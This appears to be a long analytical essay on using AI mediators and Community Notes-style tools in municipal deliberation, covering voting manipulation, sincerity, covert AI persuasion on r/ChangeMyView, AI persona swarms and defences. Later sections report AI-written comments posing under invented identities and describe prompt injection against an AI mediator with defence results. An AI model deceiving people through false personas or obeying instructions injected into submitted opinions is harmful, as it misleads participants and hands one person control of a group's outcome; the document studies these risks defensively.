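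The Habermas Machine was the first well-tested example. It drafts candidate statements and picks a winner by predicting how group members would rank them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports experiments in which small groups wrote about questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members then ranked the machine's top statements themselves, criticised the winner in writing, and ranked a revised set. Each question took about 15 minutes.

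The 5,734 participants in the 2024 paper preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who chose the AI statement at just over 56%. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read one another's opinions. The language model used is now several generations old, so these results are better evidence about the procedure than about the quality of writing a city could expect today.

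The voting rule does not protect a minority by itself. The Habermas Machine used the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose three members of a panel support the charge and two oppose it, and the machine drafts three statements:

1. The city should introduce the charge next spring.
2. The city should introduce the charge once night workers have a bus or a discount.
3. The city should drop the charge.

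The supporters rank them 1, 2, 3 and the opponents 3, 2, 1. Statement 1 beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins, even though statement 2 is nobody's last choice. This method always selects a statement that a majority ranks first. Rankings also hide how strongly people feel, although Tessler and colleagues see that as an advantage, because nobody can gain influence by exaggerating.

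In practice the machine did better than this example implies. Its drafting model was trained on statements that earlier groups endorsed, so it probably produced few candidates as one-sided as statement 1. The written criticisms also helped. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. But training does not guarantee these results. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes replacing the voting rule with one that lets a minority avoid the statements it dislikes most. In the example, such a rule could let the two opponents block statement 1 and the supporters block statement 3.

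Mediators also take up people's time, because participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* explores one way around this, in which an AI representative takes part on each person's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a similar idea with 746 Americans. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. Each participant tried three procedures on different topics and rated them out of 10:

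| Procedure | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Discussing the budget in person with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Being interviewed by an AI agent, which then joined the discussion as their representative | 6.9 |
| Being interviewed by a single AI model, which then wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Participants rated the first two procedures about equally fair. The other members of every discussion were AI agents playing invented people, so the experiment doesn't show how residents would feel about agents that bargained with their real neighbours. Participants split evenly when asked to compare being represented by an agent with a discussion among humans.

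Representation by agents creates a new kind of inequality. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 simulated discussions and measured each person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |p_j − g_j|

Here p_j is the percentage the person wanted for priority j, and g_j is the percentage the group gave it. If a resident wanted to split the charge's revenue 50/30/20/0 between buses, rebates, pavements and cycle lanes, and the group chose 40/20/20/20, the similarity would be 80. People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Influence also depended on which company's model the agent ran on, and agents built on Claude Opus 5 gained the most. A city that used agents would have to give everyone the same model and word limit, or residents who knew how to instruct an agent would have more influence.

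### Does common ground say too little or hide dissent?

One complaint about common ground is that people can agree only on statements with little content. Anthis and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked agents to write a policy in plain prose. In all 1,000 simulated discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity, and the simulated people they represented were easily satisfied with the result. Switching to a budget brought the disagreement back, because more money for one priority meant less for another.

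Participants in the 2024 experiments found the Habermas Machine's statements informative, so agreement need not be empty. But they were comparing those statements with ones written by human mediators, who are also tempted to be vague. The budget experiment suggests that asking the group a question that forces a choice is a more reliable safeguard. The city's panel could be asked how to spend the revenue, or what would have to change before each member could accept the charge, since "Residents want a city that is easy to get around" would not answer either question.

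A more serious complaint is that the search for agreement hides dissent that deserves attention. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an objection by Volpe, who argues that Jürgen Habermas never said discussion should be steered towards consensus, and that a machine optimised for consensus may undermine people's autonomy. Tessler and colleagues reply that by common ground they mean claims that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. The statements are proposals that participants can criticise or reject. That is a good answer so long as the councillors also hear about the rejections. If they see only the final statement, they will probably assume it represents what residents think.

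The danger with notes is that a true one stays hidden because one side dislikes it. *The trust consensus paradox*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reports that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events often went unpublished. The election figures fit this pattern, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not check how many of the hidden election notes were accurate, and people may write worse notes when they are angry about an election.

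People might even stop dissenting. Since September 2022, X has given raters credit for matching a note's final status, and new volunteers need enough credit before they can write notes. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ratings from before and after this change. The share of raters on the smaller side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people active throughout the period, the correlation between viewpoint and how they rated notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that people on the smaller side had begun to rate as they expected the majority to.

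Bertani and colleagues saw a similar movement towards the centre after bridging began in March 2022 and interpret it more favourably. They think volunteers may have started to judge notes on their merits because partisan approval no longer got a note published. The movement began about six months before X introduced the credits, so the credits can't explain all of it. But the data would show the same fall in partisan rating whether people had become fairer or more timid. Ratings of note quality might help to distinguish the two explanations, but the evidence is weak. Independent evaluators scored 80 notes from after the switch higher than 80 from before it, though the difference could easily have been chance.

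The council can avoid this ambiguity by not rewarding residents for agreeing with the outcome. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings are consistent after accounting for their viewpoint. A person who regularly disagrees with the majority can then keep full influence. In their tests, this weighting also predicted new ratings better than X's method.

The council should also limit its use of bridging, which is better suited to questions of relevance than to settled facts. A note that corrects the price of the charge should not need approval from both sides, because an editor can check it against the published list of settled facts. But both sides can reasonably judge whether the post about the florist needs a note saying how other shops in that town fared, and a note that only one side finds relevant would look like campaigning by the council.

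The simplest remedy is for the mediator to publish the disagreement together with the agreement. *Habermolt* cites work by Fish and colleagues on choosing several statements that represent a population's opinions proportionally, instead of one statement for everyone. The city's panel could agree that night workers need a bus before any charge begins, and the opponents could attach a paragraph in their own words explaining why they would still vote against it. The councillors would then have a specific recommendation and know who rejects it and why.

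## What makes a participant sincere and why it matters

Ratings and opinions are useful to a bridging model or a mediator because they show what residents think. They stop being useful if they come from fake accounts or from people who have been told to rate every compromise poorly. The council therefore wants sincere participants, but "sincere" could mean any of four things: that the participant is a real person, is counted only once, reports views they hold, or is open to reasons. Many of the people arguing about the congestion charge fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

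| Participant | Real person | Counts once | Reports a view they hold | Open to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid campaigner who believes the case | Yes | Yes, unless the campaign also runs extra accounts | Yes | Perhaps, but changing sides would cost the job |
| Troll who posts to make people angry | Yes | Not always | No | No |
| Devil's advocate who says so | Yes | Yes | No, but nobody is misled | Usually |
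| Stubborn but honest resident | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI agent speaking for its owner | No | Only if the owner doesn't also take part | Only if it reports the owner's view accurately | Only if the owner hears the replies |

An identity check would stop fake accounts but not trolls, who are real people and can pass it. Without a check, one person can cheaply be counted more than once. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found upvotes on sale for two cents each and reported that Reddit asks for proof that a person is behind an account only when it already suspects otherwise.

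The devil's advocate fails the third condition, but she deceives no one, and the discussion may need her. Heterodox Academy's *All Minus One Classroom Activity Playing the Devils Advocate* quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that if an important truth had no opponents, people should imagine some and supply them with the strongest arguments possible. She should still rate notes and statements according to her own views, because if she rates them as an opponent of the charge would, the engineers will count an opponent who doesn't exist.

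The AI agent is the hardest case. It isn't a person, but it could speak for a nurse who works nights and can't attend the panel. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) argues that different kinds of utterance raise different questions when an AI system produces them. "The last bus leaves at 23:10" is true or false whoever says it. "I'm worried about getting home" normally expresses the speaker's state of mind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take no position on whether AI systems have states of mind. The panel could sensibly treat the sentence as a report about the nurse, which is accurate if she is worried.

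### Seeking understanding and seeking success

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose work inspired the Habermas Machine, considered sincerity a basic commitment of speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he held that a speaker trying to reach an understanding implicitly makes three claims: that what she says is true, that it is right or appropriate to say it, and that she is sincere. Suppose the shift worker tells the panel, "I can't afford this charge." A listener could reply that the charge wouldn't apply to her hours (truth), that the panel is there to discuss air quality (rightness), or that she doesn't really mind the cost and just dislikes the mayor (sincerity). By speaking, she commits herself to answering any such challenge.

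She can answer the first challenge with her rota and the second with the panel's terms of reference. The third is much harder to answer, because any further statement is open to the same doubt. The most she can do is behave consistently over time. Heath (1998) points out in *What is a Validity Claim?* that Habermas called sincerity analogous to truth but never precisely defined the kind of claim both are supposed to be. The important difference between them for a council is that it can check whether a statement about a bus timetable is true, but it can't check a speaker's motive.

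Habermas also contrasted two ways of getting other people to cooperate. In communicative action, people try to agree on a goal because they find it reasonable. In strategic action, each person pursues their own goal and uses other people's desires and fears to achieve it. A traders' association acts communicatively if it argues that florists can't deliver by bus, and strategically if it tells a councillor that it will fund her rival unless she votes against the charge.

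Habermas accepted strategic action in settings such as markets, within legal limits, where everyone understands that the others are pursuing their own interests. If five districts bargain over the revenue from the charge, nobody is deceived when each asks for more than it expects to get. Strategic action becomes a problem when the person appears to be seeking agreement. A motorist who rates a fair compromise at zero to lower its average does this, because the engineers take the zero as his actual opinion.

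The contrast does not sort people neatly into two groups. Habermas drew an earlier version of it between labour, which aims at control, and interaction, which aims at mutual understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* notes that these can at best be idealisations, since people also communicate at work and pursue goals when they interact. The paid campaigner, for example, wants both to win and to convince people with good reasons.

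### Whether an author's motives matter

In *Aiming for Convergence Is Like Discouraging Betting*, a post on the reasoning forum LessWrong, Zack Davis says people should worry much less about motives. He is replying to Duncan Sabien, who had advised people to aim for "convergence on truth" and to behave as if others were doing the same. He argues that anyone who can judge an argument on its merits doesn't need to know whether its author is being cooperative.

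The main support for this is an analogy with prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Suppose the market price implies an 85% chance of rain on Saturday, and a trader thinks the chance is 80%. A share that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 15 cents but is worth 20 cents to her, so she buys, and if she has enough money she keeps buying until the implied chance of rain falls to 80%. She only wanted a profit, but if she was right, the forecast is now better. Similarly, a resident who wants to humiliate the council by finding an error in its traffic count has to find a real error, and everyone benefits from the correction.

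Davis defines bad faith as appearing to act from one set of motives while acting from another. By this definition, which seems right, a friend who is nice only to get something is acting in bad faith, while an opponent who openly wants to win is acting in good faith, as is a paid campaigner who names her employer.

The analogy between trading and debating is weaker when no outcome settles the dispute. A trader who is wrong about Saturday loses money that day, but a debater who wins over a crowd with a bad argument may never be penalized, especially if the crowd can't follow the better argument. Davis accepts that betting can't settle most interesting disputes, and relies on forums to reward people for being less wrong than the existing discussion. Some forums do this, but a thread about a congestion charge may well reward humor instead.

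Motives also affect which evidence people hear about. A reviewer of Davis's post agrees that arguments can largely be judged without knowing the motive, but would want different defences in a place where people pick evidence to sound convincing while posing as neutral. Suppose researchers have studied shops in 30 towns with a charge, and a resident cites three towns where sales fell. If she picked the three at random, they are strong evidence that falls were common rather than rare. She would get three falls about 11% of the time if sales fell in 15 of the 30 towns, but only about once in 4,000 times if sales fell in just three. If she searched for falls, she would have found three in either case, so her examples don't help us tell which is true. All three studies are accurate and anyone can check them, but their weight as evidence depends on how she chose them.

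A reader with enough time can correct for this by looking up the other 27 towns, but AI makes that time scarcer. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against professional canvassers, world championship debaters and others in experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they supplied more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human speed and length. A resident who could check any one of forty claims doesn't have time to check them all before the council votes.

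So Davis is right about arguments that people can check and have time to check, provided they can also find the evidence the author left out. Motives matter much more for ratings, votes and testimony that people can't check, such as the traders' association's forecast of lost sales. A rating gives readers even less to examine than a forecast. Suppose 100 opponents of the charge would all honestly rate a compromise at 0.70, but 30 of them follow a campaign's instructions and give it zero. The average falls to 0.49, and nobody can refute the zeros because they contain no argument.

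### The rules of r/ChangeMyView

One large forum has tried to require sincerity through its rules. On r/ChangeMyView, a section of Reddit that opened in 2013, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. According to the data section of *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, posters must explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters, personally hold the view, show that they are open to changing it, and be willing to talk within three hours of posting. A poster whose view changes awards the successful commenter a "delta" (Δ) and explains what changed.

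*Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) reproduces all five rules for commenters, which differ from those for posters. A direct reply must challenge some part of the post or ask a clarifying question, but no rule requires commenters to believe what they argue. This fits the distinction between arguments and testimony. A poster can test an argument whether or not the commenter believes it, but a delta is a report about the poster's own mind, so it is informative only if it is sincere. The rules therefore forbid sarcastic and joke deltas, and require an explanation to show that the change is genuine.

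Rule 3 forbids people to accuse one another of arguing in bad faith or being unwilling to change their minds. People who doubt someone's sincerity are supposed to ask clarifying questions and then, if necessary, message the moderators privately. Without this rule, people could easily avoid answering an argument by saying "you're not here to listen."

The moderators still have to decide who has broken the rules, and users often disagree with them. Koshy and colleagues asked 798 users in the United States to judge comments that other users had reported. Four of the five rules each had support from more than 70% of participants. But the estimated correlation between community opinion and the moderators' decisions ranged from only 0.14 to 0.45, depending on the rule. Reported comments are more contentious than most, so the figures probably understate agreement across the whole forum. They also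 cover rudeness and irrelevance, not just good faith. Still, if people who support a rule can't agree on whether a comment breaks it, they are unlikely to agree more readily about the commenter's motive, which they can't see.

### The University of Zurich experiment

On 26 April 2025, the forum's moderators announced that University of Zurich researchers had secretly used it to test how well AI could change people's minds. The researchers' accounts posted AI-written comments, which the forum's rules prohibited. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder puts the total at 1,783 comments over four months.

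*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, describes a system that first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, language models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, an AI judge picked a winner in a knockout tournament, and the account posted it after a delay, usually of around 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed each comment for harmful content.

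| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

Guessing the poster's identity made little or no difference. All three conditions beat the human baseline, but that baseline includes hasty comments, and each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The personalised comments also outperformed 98% of users with a record of earning deltas, which is a harder test.

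The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the others had since been deleted. If unpersuaded posters were more likely to delete their posts, the AI results are too high. Deletions probably don't explain the whole difference, though. Even if no comment on a deleted post had earned a delta, the overall AI rate would have been about 6.6%, assuming the three groups were of similar size.

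A more basic problem is that the results mix argument with false testimony. Someone who changes his mind because a rape victim disagrees with him is giving weight to her experience, but here both the victim and the experience were invented. The draft gives no separate figure for comments that used an invented identity, so nobody can tell how many deltas went to arguments that would have worked if they had been honestly labeled.

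The draft also says that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and treats this as confirmation that people struggle to tell AI text from human text. They probably do, but suspicious users might have kept quiet because of Rule 3, so the lack of complaints is weaker evidence than the draft suggests.

The results are also weak evidence about people who haven't asked for an argument. People on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, so they are unusually easy for a hidden persuader to reach. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks it had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved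 them by 0.36.

The Zurich researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the topic was important enough to justify it. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university ethics committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. The researchers also falsely told the model, in the prompt for guessing users' characteristics, that those users had given informed consent.

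Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands against the university and the researchers. The moderators said the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal, but the researchers then decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

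Sara Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether people on the forum would now trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The harm to trust doesn't depend on how persuasive the comments were. Once people know that a moving story may be invented, they have reason to discount true ones too, so honest rape victims and trauma counsellors become less able to inform anyone.

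### How a sincerity filter can take sides

Sincerity can't be observed directly, so any filter for insincere participants has to rely on proxies, such as an account's age, its tone, or how closely its posts resemble other people's. Engineers have better defences against duplicate accounts than against people who state opinions they don't hold, but even those defences are fallible, and their errors may mostly affect one side of a debate.

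Suppose 1,000 supporters and 1,000 opponents of the charge send comments to the council, and 50 on each side are insincere. A filter removes 40 of the 50 on each side. It also flags copied text, and many night workers have pasted a paragraph from their union because they have little time to write. The filter therefore removes 2% of honest supporters (19 people) but 12% of honest opponents (114 people). That leaves 941 supporters and 846 opponents, and almost three-quarters of the opponents it removed were honest.

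Maximum equal approval gives each side equal weight, which would correct the difference in numbers but would not restore the night workers' views. If the 114 would rate an answer at 0.20 because it ignores the night bus, and the other 836 honest opponents would rate it at 0.70, the true average among honest opponents is 0.64. Filtering raises the measured average to 0.70, so the answer looks more acceptable to opponents than it is.

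Other proxies for sincerity have similar problems. A filter trained mostly on formal writing may mistake an unfamiliar dialect, or a recent learner's English, for spam or machine text. One that treats anger as a sign of trolling will tend to remove the people with the most to be angry about. Discussion-quality scales that reward a respectful tone can't identify sincerity, since tone doesn't show whether people mean what they say. The forum's rule against rudeness, which applies even when the rest of a comment is solid, is defensible as a rule about conduct but would be a poor test of sincerity. The Zurich accounts drew no public suspicion and won many deltas, so a filter that looked for calm, well-argued comments might have let them through while blocking the shift worker's furious post.

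Openness to reasons is the riskiest condition to enforce. It makes sense as an entry rule on r/ChangeMyView, where people choose to have their views challenged, but residents can't opt out of a charge on their own streets. Limiting participation to open-minded people would exclude those with the firmest convictions, and moderators would be tempted to label mainly the people who disagreed with them as closed-minded. The council can ask residents to give reasons and to read the replies, but it should count a stubborn resident's rating like anyone else's.

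For the other conditions, the council can test a filter before using it. The council could choose residents at random, confirm in person who they are, and ask them to comment in their own words. These people have little reason to fake their views, so nearly all of the filter's flags among them are probably mistakes. The engineers should then compare the error rates for supporters and opponents, and for groups who write differently. Comparing the total number of accounts removed from each side would be misleading, because one side may really be running more fake accounts.

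## Keeping insincere input from deciding the result

Even a perfect filter for fake accounts would let through real residents who misreport their views. For most questions with more than two possible answers, no acceptable voting rule can guarantee that residents never benefit from lying.

### Why lying can pay under any voting rule

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, then under any such rule either one particular voter always gets her favourite, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard's proof extends to ratings and other kinds of ballot. With any of them, the best way to vote sometimes depends on how other people vote.

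Suppose a panel of 20 residents uses the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine did, to choose between a full charge, a charge with a discount for night workers, and no charge.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Full charge | Discount | No charge |
| 6 | Discount | Full charge | No charge |
| 5 | No charge | Discount | Full charge |

If everyone is honest, the discount wins, because it beats the full charge by 11 votes to 9 and no charge by 15 to 5. Now suppose the nine supporters of the full charge bury the discount, pretending to like it least although they find it an acceptable compromise. No charge then beats the discount by 14 to 6, the full charge beats no charge by 15 to 5, and the discount still beats the full charge by 11 to 9. Each option loses to one other. With three options, the Schulze method resolves this cycle by ignoring the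 narrowest victory, so the full charge wins.

They also took a risk. If the six members in the middle had preferred no charge to the full charge, the same false rankings would have made no charge the winner, the result the nine wanted least. Misreporting works best for people who know how others will vote, so the council should keep running totals secret until voting closes, though a campaign could still take its own poll. The theorem shows only that opportunities to gain by lying exist, not that they are common or easy to spot.

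Changing the conditions can remove the incentive to answer insincerely. With two options and a majority vote, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. The council can also get honest answers about the size of the fee by asking each resident for a preferred amount and adopting the median. A resident who wants a fee of 3 when the median is 5 can't lower it by answering 0, because her honest answer was already below the median. If the council used the average, answering 0 would lower the fee. The median works this way as long as people like a fee less the further it is from the amount they prefer. But possible joint statements about fairness, buses and shops can't be ordered on a single scale the way fees can. The median is also as vulnerable to fake accounts as any other rule.

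### Attempts to manipulate Community Notes

Bridging offers some protection against fake accounts, since a thousand votes from one side aren't enough to get a note shown. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), a team from Stanford and X, used real data to calculate how many extra ratings from coordinated accounts would push a weak note past the threshold. They tested the formula that predicts ratings from viewpoints, without most of the safeguards that X runs alongside it. Among notes that scored below the median, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten extra ratings. None of the notes with scores low enough to count as unhelpful could be pushed past the threshold with so few, so the danger lies mainly with mediocre notes. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, so a sincere critic might help a note she dislikes.

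The 10.7% is not the success rate of attacks on X itself, because the real system has other defences and because a note that appears attracts new ratings, which can take it down again. In response to the study, X also began recalculating each note's score using only the ratings it requested, and it holds a note back if the new score differs too much from the original. This check is harder to manipulate because coordinated accounts can't choose which notes X asks them to rate.

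Hiding a good note should be easier than promoting a bad one, because under bridging, disapproval from either side can be enough to block a note. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters. A minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down any note they recognised as helpful, even without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes.

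That collapse happened because X's filter stopped catching bad raters. X removes raters whose ratings often conflict with the final decisions, and in the simulation this worked well while bad raters were rare. Above about 12%, they changed the decisions, so their ratings no longer looked unusual. Real saboteurs would probably be less consistent than the simulated ones and worse at recognising helpful notes. The simulated algorithm also performed poorly when every rater was honest. It suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes under realistic conditions, compared with 1.3% in a small test where every rater rated every note. A shortage of ratings may therefore hide more good notes than sabotage does.

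Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, reported what may be the first documented political campaign against Community Notes. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked to remove notes from 84 posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and other Conservative accounts. They marked down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts and often submitted notes arguing that no correction was needed. An unusually high share of the corrective notes disappeared. Indicator could not establish who ran the five accounts, and it found that some of their arguments were correct.

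Many notes disappear without any campaign, though. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed and found that 13,202 of them (30.2%) later lost their helpful status. Notes on political posts and on posts by influential people were especially likely to lose that status. A prime minister's posts fall into both groups, so some of the notes that Indicator counted would probably have disappeared anyway.

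Chuai and colleagues also found that ratings surged once a note appeared, with people rating it up if they usually agreed with its author and down if they usually disagreed. Some may have been voting strategically, but others may have seen the note for the first time and disliked it. The ratings look the same in either case, so the city shouldn't treat a burst of disapproval as proof of sabotage.

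### Networks of AI personas

Campaigns used to need people to run hundreds of convincing accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026) that AI agents could take over that work. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, can work across platforms and need little supervision. They worry most about false consensus, because people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, and a swarm could supply apparently independent peers on every side of a dispute.

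Such a swarm would be particularly dangerous for bridging. If some personas posed as cyclists, others as motorists, and all of them praised the same note, the city's tool would count their praise as agreement between the two groups, which is what it was built to find.

In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, published in October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) reported no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people and AI systems to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which covers covert networks on Facebook and Instagram, is consistent with this. Every network it describes used generative AI in some way, but Meta had not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale.

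Two of those networks show how widely such operations vary. One, based in Israel and probably working for paying clients, had more than 1,200 accounts, including clusters that used AI to write relevant comments automatically and make its main accounts look popular. The other, from Russia, invented a think tank and gave its fictitious people AI-made photographs, videos and biographies. Despite these personas and about $6,400 spent on advertisements, only about 200 accounts followed its Facebook pages.

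AI personas also don't always belong to a political campaign. Sadek and Turner (2026), in *Pundit by Prompt*, identified more than 300 accounts and channels that used invented AI commentators or deepfakes of real ones. They could not confirm that the accounts were connected, and they suspect some existed to earn money from views. Even so, the automation is spreading. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as US residents and asked ChatGPT for code to manage logins and interactions on several platforms.

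DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still unclear whether such campaigns change what people think. Even if they don't, fake participants can change the council's result, because its tools count ratings and opinions directly.

### What the defences assume and whom they exclude

The council has five main defences, and each can shut out honest people.

| Defence | Main assumption | Who may be wrongly excluded |
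|---|---|---|
| Proof that an account belongs to one person | The verified person is the one taking part | People without papers, a phone or a fixed address |
| Reputation and rate limits | Most raters are honest, and cheats are unusually active | Newcomers, regular dissenters and keen volunteers |
| Detection of coordination | Campaigns behave differently from people who happen to agree | Unions, congregations and neighbours |
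| Screening of text sent to the mediator | Attacks look different from opinions | People whose honest comments read like instructions |
| Random selection | People who accept an invitation resemble those who decline | People who were not drawn or can't attend |

Proof of personhood is meant to prevent the cheapest form of cheating, in which one person counts many times. Selvam and colleagues estimated that manipulating one note under the basic formula would cost about $30, nearly all of it for accounts with verified phone numbers. Stricter checks would raise that price. But Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks create privacy risks, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Whistleblowers, such as a council employee who knows that the traffic count is wrong, may also need to stay anonymous.

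Goldberg and colleagues describe the problem as balancing privacy, free speech and authenticity. Cryptography can make this easier. An office can check that someone lives in the city, then sign a digital token without seeing its number, a technique called a blind signature. The notes tool can later confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has used the token before, but it can't connect the token to a name. This still leaves out people who can't prove where they live, unless the office accepts other evidence, such as a letter from a shelter. It also doesn't stop residents from selling their tokens or lying about their opinions.

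Reputation systems judge people by their record instead of their identity documents. Account age is a poor substitute for a record. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan and thinks somebody was probably storing them until they were old enough to look established. Past ratings are more informative, but relying on them is safe only while honest raters are in the majority on the notes that count, and the 12% figure from Truong and colleagues suggests that even a large majority may not be enough. Using past ratings also favours people with time to build a record. The shift worker may only ever care about one note, and it would be perverse for the tool to ignore her because she hadn't rated thirty others.

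Rate limits mostly stop crude automation. X checks whether a note would still score well without the ratings of the most active 0.1% of raters, and if it wouldn't, the note needs more ratings. This check bans no one, but it makes it harder for a few accounts to dominate. However, the five accounts in the UK case concentrated on 84 posts, so a rate limit loose enough for a keen volunteer would probably have let them through.

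Coordination detectors look for accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain, for example by sharing the same links at nearly the same time. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that language models make some of these signals easy to avoid, since each account can now put the message in its own words. It also cites a test in which detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated network run by language models. Meta is more optimistic, and reports that behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts still exposed the networks it removed. But its report covers only the networks it caught, so it can't show how many others escaped detection.

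The harder problem is that honest people coordinate too. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) lists viral trends and shared identity among the innocent reasons people act alike. A detector could easily mistake the night workers who pasted their union's paragraph for a network of fake accounts, so someone has to ask the union whether its members are real. Because some coordination is open and legitimate, the council could let organisations register a joint comment and state how many members support it.

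### Screening text aimed at the mediator

An AI mediator creates a new way to cheat, because residents can put instructions to the model in the opinions they submit. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A participant who does this is trying to speak for the whole group, and a model that obeys gives that person more influence than any false ranking could.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) measured the danger using opinions from British participants in the Habermas Machine experiments. For each question, he replaced one participant's opinion with an injected text and checked whether the group statement switched between agreeing, disagreeing and taking no clear side. He then added defences one at a time to a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B.

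| Defence | Statements whose position was wrong under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Screening out suspicious texts | 47.7% |
| Screening, plus reducing each opinion to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| All of the above, plus training the model to count positions before writing | 20.2% |

The screening tool flagged 99.3% of the injected texts and none of the genuine opinions, yet nearly half the statements were still wrong. The likely reason is that the small model often misjudged the balance of opinion even after the attack was removed. Gudiño-Rosero found that similar models were bad at counting positions. A larger model might do much better. The council's engineers have to test the whole system, because a detector's accuracy is weak evidence that the final statement is right.

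Even with no attack, the full set of defences changed the position of about 15% of statements. It also trains the model to follow the majority, which makes errors easy to define, but the mediator was meant to find something the minority could accept too. Reducing opinions to lists of reasons may also lose what made them worth reading. For example, "cost to night workers" doesn't convey what it's like to miss the last bus.

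The attacks worked best on evenly divided groups, where a mediator is most useful. In nearly all the models tested, attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those favouring left-wing pro-independence parties. A weakness that anyone can exploit may therefore still help one side more than the other.

The zero false alarms are encouraging, but the texts tested came from people answering a researcher's question in a short experiment. An angry resident might write "Ignore the traders' association and tell the council to fix the buses first", and the tool might flag this honest opinion because it is phrased as a command. The screening tool replaced flagged texts with a note that the opinion had been deleted. The council should instead ask the resident to rephrase, which she will probably do in a minute, so that her view stays in the discussion. Gudiño-Rosero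 warns that attackers can study any published detector and learn to avoid it, so the 99.3% success rate against known attacks may not last.

### Choosing participants at random

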